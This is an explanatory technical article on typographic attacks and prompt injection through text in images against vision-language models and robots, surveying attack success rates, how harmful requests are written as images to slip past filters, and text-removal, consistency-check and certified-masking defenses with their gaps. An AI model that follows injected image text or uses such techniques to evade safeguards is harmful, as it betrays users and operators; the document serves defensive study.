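# Removing text from images before a vision-language model reads them

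## How text in an image misleads a model, and how removal is meant to stop it

Text removal is a defense for vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a typed question and answer in words. A VLM can read words in the image, and those words can change its answer. A typographic attack puts readable words into an image, or onto an object in it, to change the model's output. The added words are called attack text, to distinguish them from text that belongs in the scene, such as a street sign. Text removal makes text unreadable before the model receives the image, either by masking (covering the region with blur or a flat patch) or by inpainting (filling it with generated background). A related method, the consistency check, compares the model's answers to the same question with the text present, removed or replaced.

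A sticker is enough to mount such an attack. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) told a simulated household robot to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They placed a sticker printed with the object's name along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the real object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 of those episodes and a knife standing in front of the sticker in the other three. The robot also kept a map of what it had seen, so a single error lasted. In several episodes it labelled the sticker as its goal, explored for some seconds more, and then came back to collect it.

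The robot's original software recognizes objects with a detector that does not respond to printed words. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP, a model that is vulnerable to them, to represent other robots that rely on it. Of 1,199 episodes, they kept only those in which the robot reached at least the final placement step when it was not under attack. The 67.8% was therefore measured on a modified robot and selected tasks, and is weak evidence of how often household robots in general would fail.

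### From picture to answer

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Its developers trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption get similar lists and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a picture, a program compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cup" and takes the best match. In the robot, true goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so Iranmanesh and Liu set the cut-off at 0.28. A sticker with the word "cup" on it scores in the same range as a cup, so no cut-off can separate them.

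A VLM combines an image encoder with a language model. The encoder, often CLIP's or one like it, divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into numbers. A connecting layer converts these numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the typed question and writes an answer. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) list LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL among the well-known VLM families that have used CLIP encoders. They trace the weakness to entanglement, meaning that the encoder does not keep what an object looks like separate from what nearby letters spell. For example, CLIP will usually misclassify a picture of a cat with "Goose" written on it.

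A VLM can take in text through the same encoder that handles the rest of the picture, so it doesn't need separate optical character recognition (OCR) software to find and transcribe the text. In *Seeing the Threat*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) showed an image of written text to an early version of LLaVA, which could not report the words accurately. They then found that the vocabulary items closest to the model's internal representation of the image included "method", "illegal" and "organ". The meaning of attack text may therefore reach a VLM's language model even when the VLM cannot transcribe the words.

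Text in an image can also mislead a model after encoding. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with a LLaVA model that used the same encoder. LLaVA could to some extent tell the pictured object from the word printed over it, but CLIP, choosing among short captions, could not. The information about the object had survived encoding, and the inserted word had drawn attention away from it. Removing the text ought to help with either kind of failure, because it happens before the image reaches the encoder.

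### Three uses of attack text

The simplest way to mislead a model with text is to add a false label, such as a note reading "taxi" beside a clock, or the robot's sticker. The object is still visible, but the model may answer with the word instead. Removal has to erase the word while leaving enough of the object to recognize. It succeeds if the model gives the answer it would have given without the label.

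An instruction works differently, because it replaces the user's task with the attacker's. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues hid instructions in ordinary photographs, using colors close to the background, and got GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, to follow them up to 64% of the time. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that signs in physical space also work, succeeding in 70% to 98% of attempts in simulated environments and in over 80% on a real ground vehicle with a camera.

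Other tests give much lower figures. Across 5,670 trials with models that plan a robot's actions, *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found attack success rates of 27.0% for GPT-4o, 29.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning referred to the text, so the model had read it and followed it. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of 12 VLMs and the scenes a wearable device might capture, found that attacks succeeded most often when the user wanted a decision or guidance. In one case, the exit is on the left and the injected text gets the model to answer "right".

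When the text in an image is an instruction, removal must leave no usable part of it legible. This is hard when the lettering nearly matches its background, as it does in the work of Nagaraja and colleagues, because the defense can only cover text it detects.

The remaining use is a harmful request written as an image. The user puts the request in a picture and types only a neutral line telling the model to follow it, hoping that safety filters check only typed text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested 1,000 such requests as images and as typed text. At the most effective font size, GPT-4o complied with 7.7% of the image versions and 35.6% of the typed ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 21.6% and 46.6%, Mistral Large 3 with 75.5% and 85.0%, and the small Qwen3-VL-4B with 48.2% and 48.9%. Using an image therefore gained the attacker nothing on these four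 models. But Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the three proprietary models with the provider's guardrails off, so they did not test whether the images would evade those filters, which is the purpose of the attack.

An image of this kind may contain nothing but the request. Removing the text then leaves a blank page, with no correct answer to recover. This blocks the whole message, and it would also block a photographed letter or a page of homework. Partial removal is also unreliable. Heavy blur over the whole image cut compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral Large 3, so blur that hides text from one model can leave it readable to another.

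### How large the effect is

The standard measurement for false labels is SCAM, a set of 1,162 photographs in which a handwritten note with an unrelated word sits next to an object. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, compared accuracy on these photographs with accuracy on the same ones with the word covered. Across 99 models of the CLIP type, which had to pick the object's name or the attack word as the better caption, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. Larger notes did more damage. VLMs got a multiple-choice question instead (is this a clock or a taxi?), and their results varied widely:

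| Model | Accuracy, word covered (%) | Accuracy, word visible (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 47.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2 | 88.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 2.7 |

On these numbers the problem looks as if it is going away, since VLMs with larger language models mostly lost less. Harder tests don't bear that out. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, measured GPT-4.1-mini at 99% accuracy on SCAM's attacked images, but at 54.8% on SELF, a benchmark in which a VLM composes misleading text to suit each image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from about 89% to 17.1%. (These are accuracies under attack, so they include some questions the models would have missed anyway.)

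Results on newer models are similar. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, put misleading text on screen in video clips and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 1.53% on simple questions about what was visible and 41.01% on WorldSense, a multiple-choice test that requires reasoning over picture and sound together. About 10% of its WorldSense answers had matched the attacker's choice before any attack, so the text accounts for roughly 31 points. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates on the same two tests were 2.60% and 56.72%.

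Judging whether a picture is a photograph or AI-generated is another hard task. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) overlaid different kinds of text on images that each model had classified correctly. Two random words made GPT-5.4 classify a real photograph as fake 6.7% of the time, a plain false label 32.9%, and a made-up file path containing the word "fake" 79.5%. For Claude Sonnet 5 the rates were 8.9%, 61.0% and 97.4%. File paths were much less effective at getting fakes classified as real, working 17.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 13.8% on Claude Sonnet 5. The most effective text overlay for that was a written instruction to answer "real", at 57.8% and 40.2%.

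The random words serve as a control because they also cover part of the picture. They flipped only 4% to 9% of the two models' answers, so most of the damage comes from what the text means. This is the main reason to expect removal to work, since destroying the meaning should remove most of the effect. The control also suggests that covering part of an image does a little harm by itself.

Lee and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to be easier to mislead, whereas in SCAM larger models tended to be harder to mislead. The difference probably comes from the tasks. An object like a clock is easy to recognize, so a strong model can discount the note beside it. When the visual evidence is weak, as with a convincing fake or a subtle question about a video, written text is more likely to sway the model. If that is right, a model's score on SCAM is a poor guide to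 whether it needs a defense on difficult questions.

### The defense in order

For the clock with the "taxi" note, a text detector (software that locates text in an image) first draws a box around the word. OCR software can also transcribe it. Any text the detector misses reaches the model unchanged.

Next, the defense chooses which boxes to act on. The simplest rule is to choose them all, but this also erases any text the question is about. In QuISE, a selective system by Lu and colleagues, the protected VLM reads the text in the image, a separate OCR program locates it, and the VLM then picks the regions that might influence its answer to the question. This leaves irrelevant text in place, but it relies partly on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, so attack text that influences the VLM's choice could escape removal.

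The defense then masks or inpaints the chosen regions. A gray patch over the note is quick and certain to hide the word, while inpainting replaces the note with an estimate of the tabletop or wall behind it. The model then receives the edited image with the user's original question. A plain removal defense returns the model's answer with no further steps.

QuISE also checks for consistency. It makes two versions of the image, each with a different replacement word in the gap, and queries the model with the same question for each. Both words are chosen to be unrelated to the question and the picture. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. If they differ, it returns the model's answer to the unedited image. For the clock, both versions should yield "clock". If the question were "What does the note say?", the two answers should differ, and QuISE would keep the original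 reading. The check requires extra queries to the model, and QuISE returns the attacker's answer whenever the two edited versions of an attacked image yield different answers.

Removal changes only the image, not the question or the model, so it also works on a model that users can reach only through a company's interface. Prompt-based defenses leave the attack text in the image and reword the request. Cheng and colleagues used more informative prompts to cut an average performance loss from 42.07% to 13.90%. Defenses inside the model need access to its workings. For example, Liu and colleagues' method switches off the encoder components that respond most to lettering.

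### Measuring success and damage

Accuracy alone hides what a defense does, because corrected errors and new errors cancel out. Lu and colleagues separate them with three measures. For each image, let *c*, *a* and *d* equal 1 if the model answers correctly on the clean image, on the attacked image, and on the attacked image with the defense, and 0 if it does not. Writing N(...) for the number of images that meet a condition:

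Recovery rate = 100 × N(*c* = 1, *a* = 0, *d* = 1) / N(*c* = 1, *a* = 0)

Harm rate = 100 × N(*a* = 1, *d* = 0) / N(*a* = 1)

Retention = 100 × (score with the defense) / (score without it), on clean text-reading tasks

The recovery rate is the share of errors caused by the attack that the defense corrects. The harm rate is the share of answers that were correct under attack but become wrong with the defense. Retention is measured on a separate set of unattacked images, with questions that can be answered only by reading text in the image, such as the price on a label.

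Suppose a model answers correctly on 95 of 100 clean images, but on only 60 of those 95 after an attacker adds text. The attack has caused 35 errors. If the defense corrects 28 of them, the recovery rate is 28/35, or 80%. If it also makes 3 of the 60 answers that were still correct wrong, the harm rate is 3/60, or 5%. Accuracy under attack rises from 60% to 85%, provided the model still gets the other five images wrong. Now suppose the same model scores 80 on clean text-reading tasks without the defense and 60 with it. Retention is 75%, a serious loss that the recovery and harm rates don't measure.

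The recovery rate also depends on how many errors there were to correct. GPT-4.1-mini scores 99% on SCAM, so it gets about a dozen of the 1,162 attacked images wrong, and a recovery rate computed from so few errors could vary widely by chance.

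## When removing text can be safe in principle

The right answer to a question about an image is a function *f*(*q*, *v*, *s*) of the question *q*, the non-text content *v* and the text *s*. Removing the text also removes whatever else the patch or inpainted region covers, so *v* becomes *v*′. Removal is safe when *q* and *v*′ are enough to determine the right answer, meaning that the text adds nothing the answer needs and erasing it leaves the other evidence intact.

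The clock with the "taxi" note meets this condition when the question is what the object is, but not when the question is what the note says. It can also fail when the word is irrelevant. If the note covers the clock's hands and the question is what time it is, erasing the note won't bring the hands back, and inpainting may add made-up ones.

Attackers have a reason to put text where erasing it would damage useful parts of the image. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) moved a fixed word across two images in steps of 10 pixels and measured how strongly it pushed a LLaVA model towards the wrong answer. The word worked best near the towel when the question was about the towel's color, and near the snake's body when the question was about the snake. Two images are weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, the most effective attack text tends to sit close to the pixels the model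 needs.

### Why the pixels may not settle it

An image may not show whether its text can be trusted, even when the text is perfectly legible. Suppose a jar in one shop costs $4 and carries a printed $4 label. In another shop the same jar costs $9, but a customer has stuck an identical $4 label over the real one. The two photographs can match pixel for pixel, so a defense that receives only the image and the question must treat them the same way, even though the right answer to "How much is this jar?" is $4 in the first shop and $9 in the second.

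Keeping the text gives the right answer in the honest shop and the attacker's answer in the other. Removing it stops the forgery but leaves no price in either photograph, and it can't recover the $9, which was never visible. Only information from outside the image, such as the shop's price list, can distinguish the two cases. If the user asks what is printed on the label, however, $4 is correct in both shops.

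Well-made attacks come close to this situation. Cao and colleagues had a language model choose a wrong but plausible answer and a suitable surface in the scene, and had an image generator draw the words to match their surroundings. In one example, pedestrians are crossing in front of a car, the right action is "Slow Down", and the added word is "Proceed". A defense can't count on odd lettering or a pasted-on look, which would give away a cruder attack.

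Relevance to the question isn't a reliable test of whether text is malicious either. Cao and colleagues tested four kinds of word on 100 image-question pairs that LLaVA-1.5-13B had answered correctly. Words that fitted both the question and the scene, such as "Bracelet" for "What is on this left wrist?", misled the model most often. Words that fitted neither, such as "Jessica" for the same question, misled it least often. A defense that erases only relevant text will usefully spare background shop signs, but it will erase the text that the user needs along with the strongest attack text.

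In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed more generally that defenses against small, meaningless changes to an image make classifiers worse at noticing small changes that do alter the right answer. They took classifiers with proven robustness and changed images within the range the proof covered. The classifiers' answers stayed the same, as the proof guaranteed, but people now put the images in a different class. The problem is easier to see with text, because the model's answer should change if the honest shop raises its price and prints a new label.

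### A break-even rule

A system that can't tell the cases apart can still pick the policy that does less harm on average. Compare removing all text from every image with removing none, and let:

- *a* be the share of images that carry attack text
- *t* be the share of questions that need text
- *G* be the accuracy that removal gains on attacked images
- *L* be the accuracy that removal loses on text-reading questions
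- *w* be the cost of an error caused by an attack, relative to the cost of an error on a text-reading question

If attacks fall evenly across questions, a fraction *a*(1 − *t*) of all cases combine an attacked image with a question that doesn't need text. Removal is worth *Gw* in each of these, on average. A fraction (1 − *a*)*t* combine a clean image with a text-reading question, and there removal costs *L*. The rule counts everything else as neutral. A clean image with no need for text has nothing to gain or lose, and on an attacked image with a text-reading question the model may well fail either way. Removing all text therefore pays when

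*a*(1 − *t*)*Gw* > (1 − *a*)*tL*

or, solving for the attack rate, when

*a* > *tL* / (*tL* + (1 − *t*)*Gw*)

If *t* = 0.1, *G* = 0.30, *L* = 0.48 and *w* = 1, the threshold is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.27), or about 15% of images attacked. With *w* = 10, it is 0.048 / (0.048 + 2.7), or 1.7%. These inputs are illustrative but not arbitrary. An *L* of 0.48 would lower a model's accuracy on text-reading questions from 80% to 32%. The model would keep 40% of its original accuracy, which is about what Lu and colleagues measured for one model when they edited the text once and trusted the result.

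The share of questions that need text varies widely between uses. In *Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering* (2021), questions that needed either comparison or text reading made up about 6% of a hand-labelled sample from a general dataset, so text reading alone made up at most about 6%. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019) puts the share at up to 21% for blind people asking about their surroundings, with questions such as what temperature an oven is set to. The table keeps *G* and *L* as above and changes only *t* and *w*. The 90% for a document reader is an assumption.

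| Share of questions that need text | Break-even attack rate, *w* = 1 | Break-even attack rate, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (general questions, upper estimate) | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| 10% (worked example) | 15.1% | 1.7% |
| 21% (blind users, upper estimate) | 29.8% | 4.1% |
| 90% (document reader, assumed) | 93.5% | 59.0% |

The size of the gain, *G*, matters as much. The handwritten notes in SCAM lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 2.7 points, so *G* could hardly exceed 0.027 against such attacks. At *t* = 0.1 and *w* = 1, the threshold would then be 66%. For a strong model facing crude attacks, blanket removal would do more harm than good in almost any realistic setting, unless an error caused by an attack was very serious.

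The rule leaves out a lot. It uses averages and assumes that removal does no damage on ordinary images. It counts a missing answer to a text-reading question as no better than a wrong one, though a user might much prefer "I can't see a price" to a forged price. It also uses one *w* for everything from a mislabelled clock to a robot that picks up a knife. Most importantly, *a* and *G* aren't fixed. Attackers who know a system removes text can switch to text that its detector misses, which lowers *G*, or target the questions where the system has to keep text.

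A system can also use different policies for different questions. If it could tell which questions need text, *t* would be 0 for some and 1 for the rest. At *t* = 0 any attack rate above zero justifies removal, and at *t* = 1 none does, which is the part of the safety condition about needed text. But the system may not be able to tell from the question alone. Answering "Can I park here?" requires text if the image shows a sign, but not if it shows a fire hydrant.

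### What a consistency check can show

A consistency check gets at the same information by experiment. In the simplest version, which compares one answer with the text and one without it, there are four outcomes, assuming that the model can otherwise answer correctly:

| Text in the image | Answers with and without the text | Which answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as a maker's name on the clock | Same | Both |
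| Needed, such as a true price | Different, or no answer without the text | The one with the text |
| Malicious, such as a "taxi" note that the model follows | Different | The one without the text, if the picture holds the answer |
| Malicious but undetected | Same, because the text is still there | Neither |

Needed text and malicious text both make the answers with and without the text disagree, but they call for opposite responses. A disagreement proves that the text influenced the answer, but not that anyone meant harm. Covering a genuine speed-limit sign can change the answer too. Even influence is proven only under two conditions. The model must give the same answer each time it gets the same input, which a model that samples its words at random may not do, and the edit must change only the text. If a gray patch also hides part of the clock, that could explain the new answer.

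QuISE compares the model's answers after replacing the text with two different words, which in most cases distinguishes the "taxi" note from a true price. This does not correct the error caused by the forged $4 label. Neither edited photograph contains a price, so the model probably won't give the same one for both, and the system falls back on the original answer, which is the attacker's. The method can also introduce an error. If a shop has its lights on and a "Closed" sign in the door, a model might answer that the shop is open both times the sign is replaced with an irrelevant word, and the system would accept a wrong answer it had not originally given.

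Agreement does not guarantee safety, because undetected attack text also produces it. To rule this out, a defense would have to cover the attack text without first detecting it.

### Certified masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, against adversarial patches, which are regions of an image where the attacker can set every pixel. It uses certified masking, which tries masks all over the image. An earlier defense, Minority Reports, also did this, but it could only raise an alarm, so an attacker could keep it from giving an answer. PatchCleanser always returns a label, and for some images it comes with a proof that no patch up to a given size, whatever its content or position, can make that label wrong. The proof also covers patches with printed words, such as a sticker that reads "taxi".

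The defender first chooses the largest patch size to protect against and builds a set of square masks, usually 36 in a 6 × 6 grid. The masks overlap enough that any patch of that size lies completely inside at least one mask. For a patch *p* pixels wide and masks that start *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide.

In the first round, the classifier labels 36 copies of the image, each with one mask applied. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they don't, it checks the labels that differ from the majority one at a time. For each, it keeps the mask that produced the label and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all of these two-mask copies also get that label, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

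The second round tests whether the first mask covered the patch. If it did, every two-mask copy is free of the patch, and the labels should agree. If it didn't, one of the second masks will cover the patch, and that copy will get the correct label, so the labels won't all be the one the attacker wants.

To turn "should" into a proof, Xiang and colleagues add a condition that they call two-mask correctness. The classifier must give the right label to the clean image under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 combinations to check, counting each mask paired with itself. When the condition holds, none of the three exits can return a wrong label:

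- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the patch and gives the right one.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label.
- A wrong majority label can't win by default, because the right label is then in the minority and survives the second round.

On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 classes, the best version classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defense. The proof held for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. Larger patches make the proof harder, and the share fell to 20.5% when the patch was half as wide and half as high as the image.

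Two-mask correctness is a strict version of the safety condition because it requires enough evidence to survive wherever the masks fall, which usually doesn't happen when the text is the evidence. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs. With normally trained classifiers, they could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images. The smaller of their two networks had an error rate of about 3% with a mask at the border and 50% to 59% with a mask over the center. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits. Against actual patches, the defense lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the larger network. Training the classifiers on masked signs raised the certified share to between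 53.5% and 60.0%. This training teaches a classifier to use whatever a mask leaves visible, but the classifier still can't recover a digit that the mask hides completely.

### Scattered text and open-ended answers

The guarantee covers only one region of limited size, and attack text might not fit within it. A line of print is long and thin, so a square mask must be much larger than the text to cover it. When Xiang and colleagues extended the masks to cover rectangles of any shape up to 1% of the image, the share of images certified in a sample from ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 49.8%. The share was 45.8% for two separate square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

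The method soon becomes impractical as the number of patches grows. To certify an image against *K* patches, the classifier must be right under every combination of 2*K* masks. With three words in different places and the same 36 mask positions, there are about 1.9 million combinations of six different masks. Six masks of the size Saxena and colleagues used could hide half the picture. A VLM given a fixed list of answers could in principle use PatchCleanser against a single sticker, with 36 or more queries per question. But the proof does not cover an attacker who can write across the whole scene.

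Open-ended answers are also a problem because PatchCleanser has to decide whether two outputs are the same. This is trivial for labels from a list, but a VLM might answer "a clock" under one mask and "a round wall clock" under another. If another language model is used to compare these answers, the proof doesn't cover that model's mistakes.

The proof also applies to a clean image with a known right answer, so it can predict how often the defense will hold but can't guarantee the answer for a particular photograph in use. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that once a patch has changed the classifier's answer, the usual two-mask test can never certify that image. Some mask covers the patch and restores the original label, so the masked and unmasked answers can't all agree. Their method uses extra masks to certify attacked images as well, and it did so for 35.1% of ImageNet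 images with a patch 16 pixels wide. It assumes the incoming image contains at most one patch.

Other successors reduce the computation certified masking needs or extend it to more kinds of classifier, but they still apply only to classification. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking, because its masks cover every possible patch position a set number of times. Its computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, and the certified share rises by up to 13.4 percentage points. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the two-round method to classifiers that give an image several labels.

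Two extensions cover models that take both images and language. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) blank out random pixels in many copies of the image, run the VLM on each copy, and return an answer from the majority. This cut attack success to between 0% and 5% on two older VLMs. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that a patch stops working once enough of its pixels are missing. That held for the patches they tested, which a computer had tuned pixel by pixel, but it is doubtful for words, since a printed word stays legible with many of its pixels gone. The vote also relies on a language model that compares each answer with the attacker's intended output, which a defender wouldn't normally know.

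*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two masks to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Because movements rarely match exactly, it measures how much each pair of masks changes the movement on clean runs and accepts differences within a calibrated tolerance. In a certified run, every movement is close to one the model would have made with the attack erased. In ten trials on a real robot, a patch cut task success from 90% to 40%, and the defense raised it to 60%, with half of those successes certified. The tolerance was strict enough that up to half of clean runs could fail certification. The method needs a way to measure the distance between two outputs, which is harder to define for sentences than for movements. It also requires the attack to fit inside one bounded region of each camera's view, and the attacks in the experiments were patches and surface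 textures, not readable instructions.

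## How completely detectors and erasers remove text

Certified masking doesn't have to find the text, but it protects against only one or two small regions. To deal with words anywhere in a scene, a defense has to locate them and then erase them, and each step can fail. If the detector finds a share *r* of the words and the eraser leaves a share *e* of those legible, the share that survives is

(1 − *r*) + *re*

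With *r* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.01, about 6% of the words survive, and most of those are words the detector missed.

### From pixels to boxes

A text detector scores how likely each point in an image is to be text, then groups the high-scoring points into boxes. CRAFT, which Baek and colleagues published in 2019, uses two score maps, one that peaks at the center of each character and one that peaks between neighboring characters of the same word. The software keeps the points where either score passes a cut-off and draws a box around each connected group. On the "taxi" note, the first map marks four letters and the second joins them into a word.

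*PP-OCRv6* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest detector in PaddleOCR, an open-source toolkit from Baidu. The network turns the image into four grids of increasing coarseness, with cells from 4 to 32 pixels apart. The fine grids preserve small letters, and the coarse ones capture large lettering and its surroundings. The network merges the grids into one map at a quarter of the original resolution and scores each point. In training, the target for each piece of text is a shrunken version of its outline, which keeps neighboring lines from running together. The software therefore has to expand each group of high-scoring points into a box that covers the whole text. According to the *PaddleOCR 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the previous version learned to handle difficult cases by training on synthetic, rotated, blurred and distorted text.

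The cut-off determines which doubtful regions the detector flags as text. Suppose a shop sign scores 0.9, a faint pencilled word 0.35 and a row of railings 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 misses the pencilled word, while a cut-off of 0.3 catches it but also flags the railings. Lowering the cut-off raises recall, the share of real text that the detector finds, and usually lowers precision, the share of flagged regions that really are text. There is reason to set the cut-off lower in a removal defense than in ordinary OCR software, because a missed word may let an attack through, whereas a false alarm only covers some railings, which is harmless unless the question is about them.

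### How much text detectors find

Zhang and colleagues report only the Hmean, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

Hmean = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table gives scores for the largest PP-OCRv6 detector and for two VLMs that had to draw boxes around the text themselves. The images come from Baidu's own benchmark.

| Kind of text | PP-OCRv6 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
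| Printed English | 93.7 | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| Handwritten English | 84.0 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Printed Chinese | 95.1 | 47.3 | 50.2 |
| Japanese | 84.3 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Warped | 88.6 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| Rotated | 93.8 | 22.1 | 10.0 |
| Artistic lettering | 69.0 | 65.2 | 52.0 |
| Industrial characters | 73.3 | 52.5 | 36.2 |
| General scenes | 82.8 | 50.2 | 32.6 |
| Average of all 16 categories | 86.2 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

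Small text is harder. When Zhang and colleagues shrank 600 test images to about a third of their width and height, the Hmean fell from 89.7% to 76.3%. Enlarging the images almost threefold lowered it by less than two points. None of the 16 categories is for Arabic, Cyrillic or Hindi, so the benchmark is a poor guide to attack text in those scripts.

An Hmean is also an imprecise measure of a defense, because it treats missed text and false alarms alike. A detector with 95% recall and 73% precision misses one word in 20, while one with 73% recall and 95% precision misses more than one in four, yet both have an Hmean of about 82.8%. The score for general scenes is consistent with any recall from 71% to 100%.

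In *Leveraging Text Localization for Scene Text Removal via Text-aware Masked Image Modeling*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the text detector CRAFT on 813 real photographs from SCUT-EnsText, a standard test for text removal. It had 69.5% recall and 79.4% precision. Newer detectors probably do better, but these results show how much text a once-standard tool can miss when nobody is trying to hide it.

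The more words an image contains, the more likely a detector is to miss at least one. If recall is 95% per word and the misses are independent, the chance of finding all the words is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, for five words and 36% for 20. At 99% recall, it is 95% for five words and 82% for 20. Real misses probably aren't independent, since words in the same faint handwriting tend to be found or missed together, and that raises the chance of finding them all. However the misses are distributed, a detector with 95% recall can't have more than a 95% chance of finding every word, or less than a 75% chance when there are five. A leftover word could do damage by itself if it is a word like "proceed" rather than "the".

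The VLMs' low scores in the table are for drawing boxes around text, and they read text much better than they locate it. In a separate reading test, Gemini 3.1 Pro transcribed 73.0% of handwritten English samples correctly, against 67.8% for PP-OCRv6. This supports QuISE's design, in which the VLM reads the text and an OCR program locates it. It also suggests that using only an OCR transcript to decide what to erase is risky, because the OCR program may garble a handwritten note that the protected model reads correctly. The transcript can also depend on the box. When Zhang and colleagues varied the margin around the same text, PP-OCRv6 gave identical readings at every margin for only 75% of samples.

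### Four ways to erase a word

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Redaction to Restoration* that image-sharpening software may be able to reverse it, because blur spreads out the letter strokes without necessarily destroying them. To hide text, the blur has to be wide compared with the letters, so a blur that hides small print may leave a headline readable.

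A flat patch overwrites every pixel in the region with one value. If *x* is the image, *m* a mask that equals 1 over the text and 0 elsewhere, and *k* the fill color, the result is

*x*(1 − *m*) + *km*

Masking removes everything inside the mask, so it is the most certain of the four methods. But it leaves a hard-edged rectangle that hides whatever else was there and may itself look like an object.

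General inpainting fills the hole with plausible content. The simplest versions work inward from the edge, giving each missing pixel a weighted average of nearby known ones. This works on a plain wall but smears a patterned one. LaMa, a widely used network from 2022, was trained on photographs with artificial holes, and its layers can use the whole image to continue a pattern such as brickwork. Diffusion models start from random noise in the hole and refine it in steps until it matches the surroundings.

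These networks are trained to restore whatever was behind the hole. On a shop sign, that is often lettering, so the network may paint new letter-like marks where the old word was. Wang and colleagues found such marks in LaMa's output even when they gave it the exact location of all the text. The marks are usually gibberish to a person, but a VLM may not treat them as blank.

Networks for scene text removal avoid this by learning from pairs of photographs, an original with text and a copy in which a person has painted the text out. Many of them take the whole image and return a text-free version, with no separate detector. Each pair takes 5 to 10 minutes of editing, and the SCUT-EnsText dataset has only 2,749 pairs for training.

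Wang and colleagues trained a text-removal network on 111,066 images that had boxes marking the text but no edited versions. Their method, text-aware masked image modeling, trains one network on two tasks. In the first, the method blanks out all the text and some text-shaped areas of background, and the network fills them in. Training scores only the background areas, so the network is never rewarded for producing letters. In the second, the network erases the text from the original image, using its output from the first task as the target. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the 2,749 pairs of original and edited images.

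### Image similarity and legibility

Researchers usually score erasers by comparing the output with the hand-edited photograph. The common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR is better, and identical images score infinity. The network of Wang and colleagues reached 37.35 dB on SCUT-EnsText. The best of four inpainting methods reached 35.41 dB and LaMa 35.25 dB, even though all four were given the true text locations and the new network had to find the text itself. The 1.94 dB gap means roughly a third less squared error, so training specifically for text removal produces images closer to the hand-edited ones.

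PSNR is a poor measure of whether a word is gone, because it averages over the whole image and a word is small. For example, a word in an image 512 pixels square might have strokes that cover 320 pixels and differ from the background by 100 levels. An eraser that does nothing leaves an MSE of 320 × 100² / 512², or 12.2, which gives a PSNR of 37.3 dB. That is about the same as the best network's average, even though the word is still legible. An eraser that removes the word completely but makes the whole image four levels brighter scores lower, at 36.1 dB.

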